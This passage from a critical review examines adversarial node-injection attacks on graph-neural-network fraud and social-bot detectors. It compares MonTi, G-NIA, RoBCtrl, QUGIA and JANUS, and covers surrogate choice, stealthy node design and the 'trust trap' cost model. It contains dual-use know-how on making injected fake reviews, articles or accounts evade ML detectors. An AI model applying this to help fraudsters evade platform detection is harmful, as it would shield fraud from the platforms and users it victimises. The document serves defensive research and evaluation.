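With a GCN surrogate, the attack hid most of the targets that the detector had caught before the attack in three of the nine cases, and almost none in another three. No detector did well on every graph. The attack had little effect on GAGA on YelpChi and on CARE-GNN on LifeIns, but on GossipCop-S it hid a quarter of the targets GAGA had caught and more than three quarters of those CARE-GNN had caught.

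MonTi had the highest rate in 25 of the 27 comparisons. G-NIA did better against CARE-GNN on YelpChi with a matched surrogate, reaching 32.45% compared with MonTi's 31.92%, from a clean rate of 29.79%. G2A2C did better against PC-GNN on LifeIns with a GCN surrogate, reaching 20.08% compared with MonTi's 19.78%, from a clean rate of 16.17%. Both gaps are small, but they contradict the paper's statement that MonTi consistently outperforms all the other methods.

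Choi and colleagues found 21 of MonTi's 25 leads statistically significant at the 5% level. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the other four are probably GCN and GraphSAGE on YelpChi with matched surrogates, and GAGA on YelpChi and CARE-GNN on LifeIns with a GCN surrogate. In the last two cases no attack had much effect, so MonTi could not lead by much.

The earlier attacks were much weaker against specialised detectors. With a GCN surrogate on GossipCop-S, G-NIA raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate from 48.02% to 60.67% and GAGA's from 21.68% to 25.76%. Some attacks reduced misclassification. For example, when TDGIA attacked a GCN on GossipCop-S, the rate fell from 46.70% to 42.93%.

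### Are specialised detectors harder to fool?

Choi and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors are generally more robust than ordinary GNNs because they can handle heterophily. The ordinary GNNs had these misclassification rates before and after MonTi's attack with a matched surrogate.

| Misclassification rate (%) | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 46.70 → 92.60 | 26.04 → 97.05 | 11.29 → 94.30 |
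| YelpChi | 87.14 → 92.23 | 43.81 → 65.31 | 35.12 → 93.27 |
| LifeIns | 27.72 → 99.47 | 13.70 → 60.97 | 16.75 → 100.00 |

On LifeIns, with matched surrogates, the specialised detectors mislabelled between 21% and 35% of the targets after the attack, while the ordinary GNNs mislabelled 61% to 100%. GAGA also did much better than any ordinary GNN on the other two graphs.

The evidence for CARE-GNN and PC-GNN is weaker on the public graphs. On GossipCop-S, both end up at about 90%, only a few points below the ordinary GNNs. Their rates rose less, partly because they started high. On YelpChi with a GCN surrogate, PC-GNN ends up slightly worse than all the ordinary GNNs with matched surrogates. Choi and colleagues did not attack GraphSAGE or GAT through a GCN surrogate, so the comparison may be unfair to PC-GNN.

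Misclassification rates also depend on the score threshold each detector uses to label something as fraud. A GCN that labels 87% of fake reviews benign may give nearly everything a low fraud score. An insurer with enough staff to investigate 1,000 claims might take the 1,000 with the highest scores, whatever their labels, and would want to know how far the attack moves fraudulent claims down the ranking. AUC after the attack would help measure this, but Choi and colleagues report AUC only for the clean graphs.

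### Why a poor surrogate can work better than a matched one

On YelpChi, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate from 29.79% to 55.59% when it used a GCN surrogate, but only to 31.92% when it used another CARE-GNN. An attacker would normally expect a surrogate that resembles the victim to work better. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* warns that attacks designed on a surrogate may transfer poorly when the surrogate and the victim have different decision boundaries.

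The GCN was also a poor fraud detector, with an AUC of 0.58 on the clean YelpChi graph, compared with 0.82 for CARE-GNN. Choi and colleagues do not discuss the reversal.

One possible explanation is that CARE-GNN's neighbour selection blocks the gradients MonTi needs for training. If CARE-GNN drops an attack node as too dissimilar, a small change to the node's attributes normally doesn't bring it back, so the gradient through that link is zero and can't be used to improve the node. A GCN includes every neighbour, so every attack node linked to a target receives a training signal. Nodes trained against a GCN may then pass the real CARE-GNN's filter, even though training on that filter could not have produced them.

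The evidence for this interpretation is mixed. Two results fit it. PC-GNN also drops neighbours and shows the same reversal on YelpChi, where the rate rose from 59.13% on the clean graph to 94.21% with the GCN surrogate but only 69.93% with the matched one. GAGA keeps all its neighbours, and the matched surrogate worked better against it on all three graphs. But the matched surrogate also did slightly or clearly better against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on GossipCop-S and LifeIns, where they use the same kind of filter. For the interpretation to hold, hidden gradients would have to matter much more on YelpChi than on the other graphs, and it isn't obvious why they would.

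The GCN surrogate should have provided a poor training signal too. The victim GCN mislabelled 87.14% of the YelpChi targets before any attack, and the surrogate was presumably similar. MonTi's training objective ignores targets that the surrogate already labels benign, so about seven in eight would have contributed nothing to training at the start. The attack raised the victim GCN's misclassification rate by only 5 percentage points, while the same approach raised CARE-GNN's by 26 points and PC-GNN's by 35.

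Perhaps MonTi's attack nodes disrupt these two detectors in a way that depends little on the surrogate's predictions. On YelpChi, an attack node may take extreme values on all 32 attributes, and dozens of such nodes could push a detector towards a "benign" label without careful tuning. Attack nodes with random attributes or random links would be a good check, but Choi and colleagues tested these only on GossipCop-S.

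Researchers could test the gradient explanation more directly by counting how many attack nodes pass the filter under each surrogate. They could also train MonTi on a version of CARE-GNN that gives dissimilar neighbours a small weight rather than dropping them. If this surrogate worked much better than the original CARE-GNN, hidden gradients would be the likely cause of the difference.

Whatever the cause, the matched-surrogate result for CARE-GNN on YelpChi understates how vulnerable the detector is. An attacker with less information about the detector could reach 55.59% within the same budget. A defender who saw only the matched-surrogate rise from 29.79% to 31.92% would wrongly conclude that the detector was nearly immune.

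### Larger gangs and bystanders

Choi and colleagues divided 909 target sets from GossipCop-S into three groups by $B$, the total number of targets and their direct neighbours. The rates below are for MonTi with a GCN surrogate.

| Misclassification rate (%) | $B$ up to 10 (277 sets) | $B$ from 11 to 1,000 (316 sets) | $B$ above 1,000 (316 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.04 → 58.69 | 51.30 → 83.39 | 55.00 → 98.70 |
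| PC-GNN | 54.46 → 61.63 | 58.35 → 86.44 | 61.41 → 98.22 |
| GAGA | 16.39 → 27.95 | 11.59 → 27.97 | 28.66 → 56.14 |

MonTi's effect grows with $B$ for all three detectors. For CARE-GNN, the increase is 11 percentage points in the smallest group and 44 in the largest, where it misses almost all the targets. GAGA still catches nearly half of them in that group. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN filtering camouflage only at the level of individual nodes.

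They interpret the pattern as a warning about large fraud gangs, but $B$ mostly measures how well connected the targets are. A gang with a single fake article linked to 1,000 others falls in the top group, while a gang of ten fake articles with no other neighbours falls in the bottom one. Gangs with a larger $B$ also had more attack nodes. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the number of targets while keeping the number of attack nodes and the targets' connections fixed.

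The breakdown also uses a different average from the main results. CARE-GNN's overall clean rate is 48.02%, but all three groups have higher rates, which would be impossible if the overall rate were a weighted average of them. Perhaps the breakdown counts each target set equally. The comparison between groups is more informative than the exact rates.

The attacks had almost no effect on the misclassification rate for non-target test nodes. With a GCN surrogate, CARE-GNN's rate fell from 18.72% to 18.65% on GossipCop-S and from 22.89% to 22.86% on YelpChi, and stayed at 0.52% on LifeIns. On GossipCop-S, the rate includes honest articles that the detector wrongly flags. The changes for PC-GNN and GAGA were just as small.

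Choi and colleagues explain this by the small number of attack nodes, all placed around the target set. A platform that monitored only its detector's overall accuracy would miss the attack. However, GossipCop-S has about 6,600 test nodes, and an average over that many could hide large changes among the targets' neighbours. Opposite changes also cancel out in the average. If the attack nodes make the detector more likely to label nearby nodes benign, it will miss some other fraud but also raise fewer false alarms. Separate error rates for the targets' fraudulent and honest neighbours would show whether this happens.

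### Why the results differ between graphs

Choi and colleagues suggest two reasons for MonTi's success on GossipCop-S. The graph is denser and has larger gangs, so the attacker can choose from a wider range of structures. Its attributes are also continuous, like those of YelpChi. LifeIns has discrete attributes, which restrict what an attack node can look like.

Earlier results for G-NIA support the second reason. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the method, each attack injected one node to make a GCN misclassify three targets at most two steps apart. It succeeded for 92.62% of targets on Reddit and 95.42% on ogbn-products, which have continuous attributes, but only 63.51% on Citeseer, which has discrete attributes. The paper attributes the lower rate to the small attribute budget on Citeseer. The graphs also differ in other ways, so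 the comparison does not isolate the effect of attribute type.

The results for ordinary GNNs on LifeIns are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the attacks fooled these models despite the discrete attributes. MonTi raised GAT's misclassification rate from 16.75% to 100% and GCN's from 27.72% to 99.47%. TDGIA did far better on LifeIns than on the other graphs, raising GCN's rate to 83.28% and GAT's to 96.60%.

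Sparsity probably helps the attacker on LifeIns, where attack nodes can make up more than half of a target's neighbours. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN may resist the attack because their filters drop many of those nodes, or because they rely more on the claim's own attributes, which the attacker cannot change. The published results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

The share of nodes with labels may also affect how well GAGA resists attacks. Choi and colleagues trained the detectors with labels for 10% of the nodes on LifeIns and 40% on the other graphs, and GAGA's grouping offers less protection when few neighbours have labels. This would explain why the attacks affected GAGA more than CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on LifeIns but less on the other graphs. It wouldn't explain why MonTi with a GCN surrogate added 20 points to GAGA's rate on GossipCop-S and fewer than 2 on YelpChi, since 40% of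 the nodes had labels in both.

### One new account per social bot

Researchers have used similar attacks against detectors of social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate human users. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) added one new account with one link for each bot they wanted to hide. The attack had to make the detector label both the bot and the new account as human, a stricter goal than in the fraud experiments.

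The researchers adapted G-NIA and trained it on a surrogate model that distinguishes between types of link. G-NIA generates an account as a vector inside the model, so they added a step that converts this vector back into profile data. They attacked four GNNs used for bot detection: GCN, R-GCN, HGT and Simple-HGN. They averaged the results of each experiment over five runs.

On Cresci-2015, a dataset of 5,301 Twitter accounts, the detectors labelled about 95% of the target bots human after the attack and flagged at most 0.06% of the injected accounts as bots. On parts of the newer and larger TwiBot-22, the attack's success rate ranged from 73.73% against R-GCN to 93.97% against GCN, and the detectors flagged between 2.66% and 12.94% of the injected accounts.

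The detection rates are averages, and the rates varied widely between runs. For Simple-HGN on TwiBot-22, the average over five runs is 7.39%, with a standard deviation of 14.78. Five non-negative numbers can have a standard deviation of exactly twice their average only if four of them are zero. Simple-HGN must therefore have flagged none of the new accounts in four runs and about 37% of them in the fifth.

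A bigger problem is that Wang, Nie and colleagues do not report how many bots the detectors missed before the attack. *ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 91.77% for a GCN on Cresci-2015, where 63% of the accounts are bots. Even if all its mistakes were missed bots, that GCN would miss only about 13% of them. Unless the detectors in the 2023 study were much worse, most of the 95% must be due to the attack.

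No such argument works for TwiBot-22, because only about 9% of the accounts in the parts used are bots. A detector could miss three quarters of them and still be right about 93% of the time. R-GCN's results suggest that something like this may have happened. R-GCN's rate stayed between 74% and 75% when the new account was a copy of the target in the model's internal representation, when the new account's link was random, when the surrogate was a plain GCN, and when the attack came from a different part of the network. We would expect this if R-GCN already missed about 74% of the bots before the attack. The rate rose to 79% with a deeper surrogate, so the attack could have some effect, but the size of that effect is unknown without the rate before the attack.

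### RoBCtrl and its accuracy figures

Yang and colleagues' attack, RoBCtrl, simulates an operator with 200 bots. It generates 50 new accounts by slightly altering real users' data with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. The other 150 are existing bots from the dataset. A reinforcement-learning program for each type of bot then chooses which accounts to link to the targets, using a GCN as the surrogate.

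RoBCtrl is a hybrid of injection and modification, because only the links from the 50 new accounts count as injection. The links between the 150 existing bots and existing targets modify the original graph. RoBCtrl's edge budget is between 0.35% and 15% of the edges already in the graph. This comes to about 2,100 new links on Cresci-15 (called Cresci-2015 in the 2023 study) and 5,950 on MGTAB, a much denser graph of Twitter accounts.

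Yang and colleagues report the detector's accuracy before and after the attack, which can't be compared with a misclassification rate for chosen fraud nodes. These are their results for three of the six victims.

| Accuracy (%) | Cresci-15 | MGTAB | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 91.77 → 63.17 | 78.50 → 76.05 | 79.12 → 71.93 | 83.31 → 70.83 |
| GAT | 91.96 → 48.22 | 73.01 → 72.22 | 85.54 → 54.09 | 83.41 → 72.21 |
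| GraphSAGE | 95.14 → 56.63 | 85.67 → 83.39 | 85.37 → 84.01 | 86.45 → 84.59 |

The attacks do a lot of damage on Cresci-15 and little on MGTAB. Yang and colleagues say this is because MGTAB is a denser network, so a few thousand added links change it proportionally less. They say GraphSAGE stays stable on the two large graphs because it samples neighbours at random and so often leaves out the new links.

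Small drops in accuracy can be misleading, however. About 73% of the labelled accounts in MGTAB and MGTAB-Large are human, so a detector that labelled every account human would be about 73% accurate. GAT was no better than this on MGTAB before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose. On MGTAB-Large, GCN and GAT fell to about this level from 83%. Without separate error rates for bots and humans, we can't tell whether they had almost entirely stopped catching bots or were mislabelling more accounts of both kinds.

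The contrast between the graphs may not be reliable either, because the accuracies in the table come from a single random seed. RoBCtrl reduced GAT's accuracy on Cresci-15 to 48% in the first set of experiments, but only to 78% in a second set. On MGTAB, it reduced the accuracy of another GNN, APPNP, from 84% to 77% in the first set and to 52% in the second. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

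### Which attack came first

Yang and colleagues call RoBCtrl the first multi-agent reinforcement-learning framework for attacking GNN-based bot detectors. They do not claim it is the first injection attack on such detectors, and they cite the 2023 study as an attack on individual accounts. They also cite a 2022 study that used multi-agent reinforcement learning against bot detectors, but describe the detectors in this line of work as relatively primitive. RoBCtrl's novelty is therefore its combination of methods and its coordinated control of many bots.

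Wang, Nie and colleagues have the stronger claim to the first injection attack on bot detectors. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack of the same design, which places one fake account next to another so that both escape detection. If fake accounts count as fraud, the 2023 study further weakens Choi and colleagues' claim to be the first to attack GNN-based fraud detectors. Their paper does not cite it.

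### Independent evidence

No known study has independently replicated MonTi's results, although Choi and colleagues have published their code. The July 2026 paper that introduced TIRBA compared it with TDGIA, G2A2C and two other attacks, but not with MonTi, and used only citation graphs. The misclassification rates for CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA all come from one research group, which also designed the most successful attack.

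The closest outside evidence is about changes to existing records. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) presents GNNev, a tool that checks whether changes within a given budget can alter a model's prediction. Its tests included fraud graphs from Amazon and Yelp. In one test, it found successful attacks on 29.1% of nodes for a GNN that averages over neighbours. In one Amazon example, either changing the length of a username or adding one link was enough to make the model label a fraudulent user benign.

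GNNev's results confirm that small changes can flip the label of a fraud node in an ordinary GNN. GNNs that average over neighbours were more vulnerable than those with other kinds of aggregation, which suggests that averaging is a weak point. But the results don't show how often injected nodes would succeed, and they don't cover the specialised detectors. A replication could start with CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on YelpChi, where the choice of surrogate made the most difference, and retrain the victim model for each run.

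## Whether fraudsters could create the added nodes and keep them unnoticed

The success rates so far assume that the attacker can put every designed node into the graph and that it stays there. Staying within a budget doesn't guarantee that any real review, article or claim would have the chosen links and attributes, or that the new records would look ordinary enough for the platform to leave them alone. An attack can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a gang can easily post a word-for-word copy of an honest review, but a duplicate filter may catch it. Perfectly average attribute values would attract no attention, but there may be no text that produces them.

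### Links that follow from the review

Nobody draws the edges in YelpChi by hand. A review has one author, one product, one star rating and one date, and its links follow from these. Suppose the gang's ten fake five-star reviews all date from May. The restaurant has 120 five-star and 60 four-star reviews in total. May brought 30 reviews, of which 20 gave five stars and 8 gave four. June has brought 24 so far, of which 12 gave five stars and 7 gave four. A new review from an account with no other reviews then gets these links:

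| New review of the restaurant | Links | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| five stars, May | 120 + 30 − 20 = 130 | all ten |
| four stars, May | 60 + 30 − 8 = 82 | all ten |
| five stars, June | 120 + 24 − 12 = 132 | all ten |
| four stars, June | 60 + 24 − 7 = 77 | none |

A new review that shares a month with one target also shares it with the other nine and with 20 more reviews, so the gang can't link it to only three of the targets. MonTi can choose individual links because it scores every possible edge separately. The gang also can't backdate a review posted in June to May. To link a single review to targets on different restaurants, the gang would need the accounts that posted those targets.

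The edge budget therefore lets the attacker choose edges that no review could have, but its limit of about 83 edges per attack node is too strict. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) reports that the average fake review in YelpChi has 143 links to reviews with the same product and rating, 25 to reviews of the same product in the same month, and 0.3 to reviews by the same user, so a typical new review would exceed the budget as soon as the gang posted it.

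In the news graph, edges between articles come from users who tweeted both. To link a new article to two existing ones, the gang would have its accounts tweet all three. The two existing articles would then share those users too, which could create an edge between them. Under the formal definition, an injection attack adds no edges between existing nodes, so some attacks that a gang could carry out on this graph fall outside the definition. Outsiders can't check this for LifeIns, because its edge definitions are confidential.

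It is unclear how much of MonTi's effect depends on impossible edges. Even the random edges that worked fairly well on GossipCop-S weren't added in groups that would occur together. A better test on YelpChi would choose a user, product, rating and date for each attack review, then add the links that those choices determine.

### Edits that rebuild every link

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim ran a test of this kind on YelpChi, although they changed existing fake reviews rather than adding new ones. Their attacker can move a review to an account with a history or to a new one, change its rating, or shift its date. After each change, the program removes the links that no longer apply and adds all those that now do. For comparison, they also let the attacker add or remove individual links, whether or not a real review could have them.

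The attacker has a budget for each fake review, and every action uses some of it. In the cheap-account scenario, a new account costs 0.5, an account with a history costs 2, and a new rating or date costs 1. In the costly-account scenario, either kind of account costs 25. The results below are AUCs, so a value under 0.5 means the detector ranks fake reviews as less suspicious than honest ones.

| AUC on YelpChi | No attack | Individual links, budget 2 | Rebuilt links, cheap accounts, budget 2 | Rebuilt links, cheap accounts, budget 5 | Rebuilt links, costly accounts, budget 5 | Same type of model without the graph |
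|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.796 | 0.181 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.771 |
| R-GCN | 0.916 | 0.043 | 0.520 | 0.436 | 0.850 | 0.837 |
| Boosted trees | 0.959 | 0.442 | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

R-GCN is a GCN with separate weights for each relation. The other two models use a node's own attributes and the average attributes of its neighbours in each relation.

Rebuilding the links makes the attack much weaker. With a budget of 2, R-GCN falls to 0.520 rather than 0.043, and logistic regression barely changes. A single new rating replaces well over a hundred links, but the attacker has to accept whatever reviews come with it, whereas an attacker who edits individual links can pick the most benign-looking reviews in the data, whatever product they concern. The comparison isn't exact, because changes also use up the budget at different rates in the two attacks.

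Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim say the rebuilt links confirm their conclusions about individual links. The claim holds for R-GCN and boosted trees when accounts are cheap, since both do worse than the same type of model without the graph. It doesn't hold for logistic regression at a budget of 2, or for R-GCN when accounts are costly.

The search also missed stronger attacks in at least one case. Any attack within budget when accounts are costly is also within budget when they are cheap, so the AUC should never be higher with cheap accounts. For logistic regression at a budget of 5, however, it is 0.762 with cheap accounts and 0.746 with costly ones. The true worst-case AUC for realistic edits may therefore be lower than the values in the table.

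### From an attribute vector back to a text

Fraudsters may also be unable to give the added nodes the attributes that an attack method chooses. The method outputs a list of numbers, but the platform computes those numbers from a review that the gang has to post. MonTi limits each continuous attribute separately, so some combinations could be impossible. For example, if one attribute is the number of words in a review and another is the number of words in capitals, the method could output values for a one-word review with 50 capitalised words. If an attribute summarises the author's past behaviour, the gang also needs an account with a matching history.

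Some attributes are easier to turn back into a record than others. In citation graphs such as Cora, each attribute records whether a paper contains a certain word, so an attack node's attributes are a list of words to use or avoid. Someone could write a text that fits a short list, though it might read oddly. The 768 numbers that describe an article in GossipCop-S have no such individual meaning. Such numbers usually come from a language model that has processed the text, and most combinations of values probably don't correspond to any readable article.

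In a realistic attack, the attacker would also have to find a text whose features are close to the desired ones, compute the text's actual features, and run the detector again with those. A poor match would weaken the attack, and if the closest text is gibberish, a moderator or a language model could spot it. The attacker could instead write many ordinary articles and post the ones that help the attack most. This limits the choice of features but guarantees that a real text can produce them.

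Choi and colleagues' test with attributes copied from real articles suggests that a gang may not need unusual text to attack CARE-GNN. Against GAGA, most of the attack's effect came from designed attributes, and nobody knows whether an article could produce them.

Unlike most studies, the social bot study by Wang, Nie and colleagues converted each designed vector back into profile data. The two newer methods described next, QUGIA and JANUS, are meant to make injected nodes look natural, but they produce only vectors.

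### Why injected nodes stand out

An attack node works because it differs from the nodes around its target, but this difference also makes it detectable. In a graph with high homophily, linked nodes usually have similar attributes, so a defender can compare each node with the average of its neighbours and treat links between dissimilar nodes as suspicious. GNNGuard, a common defence, weakens or removes such links.

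Chen and colleagues responded in 2022 with the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO), an addition to existing attacks that makes them preserve the graph's homophily. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested how much HAO weakens attacks by running TDGIA and another attack, AGIA, with and without it on six citation graphs. They attacked three ordinary GNNs and three with defences, including GNNGuard. The attacker could add up to 5% new nodes, each with no more links than the graph's average node.

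The table shows their results on two of the graphs at the 5% limit. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Accuracy after the attack (%) | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | AGIA | AGIA with HAO | QUGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, no defence | 89.9 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Cora, with defence | 98.4 | 90.9 | 98.1 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| arXiv, no defence | 90.0 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| arXiv, with defence | 98.9 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 85.6 | 76.5 |

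These figures, which Liu and colleagues call test accuracy, are probably the share of originally correct predictions that remain correct after the attack. They can't be accuracy over all test nodes, because an ordinary GCN mislabels roughly a fifth of the nodes in Cora even without an attack.

HAO weakened AGIA against undefended models and strengthened it against defended ones in all 18 combinations of graph and node budget. The losses were small, often around one percentage point, while the gains reached 16 points. HAO therefore seems worth using for an attacker who doesn't know whether the platform has such a defence.

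### QUGIA starts from a copy of the target

QUGIA, the attack that Liu and colleagues propose, avoids standing out by starting from a copy. It links each new node to a target and to some of the target's neighbours, and gives it the target's own attributes. Then it changes a fixed number $K$ of them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = s \odot \tilde{x} + (1 - s) \odot x_{\text{target}}$$

Here $s$ is a list of zeros and ones with $K$ ones, $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $\tilde{x}$ holds the lowest or highest permitted value of each attribute, whichever is further from the target's. The new node copies the target's attributes except for the $K$ where $s$ is 1, which take their values from $\tilde{x}$.

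QUGIA then searches for the most damaging attributes to change. It tries a selection, queries the victim model, and keeps the selection if the model's scores move closer to an error. It guides the next selection with a running estimate of how useful each attribute has been. It tries many new attributes early on and later mostly reuses those that have worked.

The defences made almost no difference to QUGIA. On Cora, 81.5% of predictions survived without a defence and 81.8% with one. On two graphs, QUGIA also changed the distribution of similarities between nodes and their neighbours much less than TDGIA without HAO did. But QUGIA had an advantage in these tests because it received responses from the victim model, while TDGIA and AGIA relied on a surrogate model with the same architecture.

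The queries are also a weak point in practice, as they are for Cluster Attack. A platform could notice a new review that keeps changing between trials, and the similarity measurements miss these changes because they cover only the final graph.

The copying may also not carry over well to fraud. Nodes in the citation graphs have hundreds or thousands of attributes, so changing a few leaves the new node close to the original. A Yelp review has only 32, so setting eight of them to extreme values would alter a quarter of the record. A near-copy of a fake review could also draw attention to the original.

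### JANUS imitates the surrounding nodes

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) object in *JANUS* that similarity between neighbours is only an indirect sign that a node is natural. Their method compares the new node's attributes directly with those of real nodes near the target. They also try to keep the overall structure natural, since several added nodes that each look normal may together form a visible pattern.

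For the attributes, JANUS uses optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. The penalty for a new node with attributes $x$ is

$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j = 1$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the attributes of well-connected nodes near the target. With only these conditions, the minimum puts all the weight on the closest node, so the penalty is the squared distance to a single real neighbour. Zhang and colleagues call it a squared Wasserstein distance, but that would require equal weights of $1/n$ and would give the average squared distance. The first version rewards near-copies of one real node, while the second pulls every new node towards the local average. Which of these the program computes depends on details of its approximate solver.

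For the structure, a second network learns to distinguish real parts of the graph from attacked ones, and JANUS learns to generate structures that this network classifies as real. JANUS also feeds a random code into the generator and trains another network to recover the code from the resulting structure, which encourages different codes to produce recognisably different structures. Recovering the code doesn't by itself make the structures realistic, so JANUS relies on the second network for that.

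In the main tests, each attack added one node with one edge. A GCN mislabelled 60.7% of targets on Cora under JANUS, compared with 39.1% under G2A2C and 19.1% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, could pick out the injected nodes in a graph of Amazon products. It had an AUC of 0.90 against TDGIA with HAO, so nodes that preserve homophily can still be obvious outliers by another measure. Against JANUS, its AUC was only 0.48, no better than guessing.

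The attacks tested against defences were far easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 nodes to the 3,327 in Citeseer, an increase of 30%, and added 20% to the product graph. GNNGuard mislabelled 60.4% of the Citeseer targets under JANUS and 49.6% under TDGIA with HAO, but a platform would notice growth on this scale even if each new account looked natural.

### Does stealth cost success?

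Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth helps an attack succeed. When they removed the parts of JANUS that make nodes look natural, its success rate against an undefended GCN on Citeseer fell from 66.9% to 43.2%. This seems to contradict the results for HAO, which weakened attacks on undefended models.

With the same budget, the best attack that has to look natural can't be stronger than the best attack overall, because natural-looking attacks are a subset of all attacks. The extra objectives must therefore have helped JANUS find better attacks by improving its search, perhaps by giving it useful feedback at every step. JANUS without these objectives was a weak baseline anyway, since G2A2C reached 50.3% on the same graph. HAO shows more clearly how much stealth weakens an attack, because it adds a restriction to attacks that already work well without it.

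Reusing the same cover nodes may also expose a gang of fraudsters, because it gives a retrained detector a pattern to learn even if no single link looks suspicious. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim trained detectors on data in which fraudsters had already disguised their links. R-GCN's AUC on YelpChi was 0.976 when the fraudsters had concentrated their links on the same cover nodes, which was higher than on the clean graph, but only 0.601 when they had spread the links over varied nodes. The test used a single random seed and involved links to existing nodes rather than added ones.

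QUGIA and JANUS were tested only on graphs that contain no fraud. Homophily may be a poor standard for what looks normal on a fraud graph, where many links join nodes with different labels. Attribute similarity may work better for spotting attack nodes on YelpChi, because a node with extreme values on all 32 attributes would probably stand out.

### What each link costs

Edge budgets usually count every new link as equally expensive. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim instead give each relation two prices, one for adding a link and one for removing it. A fraud node can afford any combination of changes that satisfies

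$$\sum_r \left(c_r^{+} b_r + c_r^{-} k_r\right) \le B$$

where $b_r$ and $k_r$ are the numbers of links added and removed in relation $r$, $c_r^{+}$ and $c_r^{-}$ are their prices, and $B$ is the budget. It can remove only links to other fraud nodes. The units are arbitrary, since doubling all the prices and the budget changes nothing.

The prices stand for behaviour. On Yelp, a fraudster adds a same-user link by posting from an account with a history and avoids one by using a fresh account. Adding a same-rating link is easy, but avoiding one means giving a different rating, which may defeat the purpose of the fake review. These are the two sets of prices for YelpChi:

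| Relation | Cheap identities: add / remove | Costly identities: add / remove |
|---|---|---|
| same user | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
| same product and month | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| same product and rating | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |

With cheap identities and a budget of 2, a fake review could gain two links to reviews of the same product, or drop up to four links to other fake reviews by the same user. If identities are costly, even a budget of 20 is too small to change any same-user links.

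In most of these experiments, the fraud nodes change their own links to existing nodes, so these are not injection attacks in the strict sense. In a separate test with one random seed, the attacker instead linked the targets to fake identities, and each link used 1 unit of the budget. On YelpChi with a budget of 2, the AUC of the boosted trees fell to 0.058, compared with 0.444 when the attacker could use only existing nodes. R-GCN did about equally badly in both cases. New nodes can therefore be considerably more dangerous than existing ones, at least for some detectors and when links to either kind use the same amount of the budget.

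### The trust trap

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim use these prices to ask whether a platform would do better to ignore the graph. They compare each graph detector with a graph-free model that uses only the nodes' own attributes. The graph detector is in a trust trap if

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} > 0 \ge \Delta_{\text{rob}}(B, c)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is its advantage over the graph-free model on clean data and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is its advantage under the worst attack that the budget $B$ and prices $c$ allow. In other words, the detector looks better in ordinary testing but does no better once fraudsters respond to it. On YelpChi, CARE-GNN had a clean AUC of 0.846, compared with 0.836 for the graph-free neural network. With cheap identities and a budget of 2, it fell to 0.773. The graph-free model stayed at 0.836, since changes to links don't affect it.

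They tested six detectors on five graphs under three combinations of prices and budget, which makes 90 settings. The detector was in a trust trap in 58 of them. Counting the published results by graph gives:

| Graph | Settings with a trust trap, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| YelpChi | 16 |
| Amazon reviews | 9 |
| FDCompCN (financial statements of Chinese companies) | 0 |
| S-FFSD (simulated card payments) | 15 |
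| Tolokers (banned crowd workers) | 18 |

The total understates the problem because in 30 of the 90 settings, including all 18 on FDCompCN, the graph detector had no advantage on clean data and so could not be in a trap. On FDCompCN, R-GCN's AUC fell from 0.631 to 0.003, but it was already worse than the graph-free model before the attack. In the other 60 settings, the graph detector lost its advantage in 58. The exceptions were two detectors on YelpChi when identities were costly.

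These results assume a very capable attacker, who knows the detector and which nodes are benign. The attack was weaker when it used a surrogate model trained on different labels. On YelpChi, R-GCN's AUC then fell to 0.237 instead of 0.055, and the boosted trees' AUC fell to 0.742 instead of 0.444. Both detectors still did worse than their graph-free counterparts. On Tolokers, both did slightly better than their graph-free counterparts at the smaller budget.

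A gang can also pool its money and spend it on the members that are easiest to hide. With an average budget of only 0.5 per fake review, a gang lowered R-GCN's AUC on YelpChi to 0.673. When each attacked member also incurred a coordination cost of 1, the AUC fell only to 0.756, which is still below the graph-free model's AUC.

Ignoring the graph protects a platform only against attacks through links, and a real gang has no reason to leave its existing records unchanged. When fraudsters could also change the attributes of their own reviews on YelpChi, the AUC of the boosted trees, which don't use the graph, fell from 0.933 to 0.841 under the smallest change tested and to 0.661 under the largest.

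### Assumed prices and missing field evidence

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim assumed all the prices in this model rather than estimating them from a platform's records, and they warn against treating the results as a measure of any deployed system's vulnerability. To check whether the trap depends on the prices they chose, they drew random prices for a logistic regression model. The trap remained in 95% of the 320 cases in which the model had an advantage on clean data. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend much on the prices, at least for this simple model with individual link changes.

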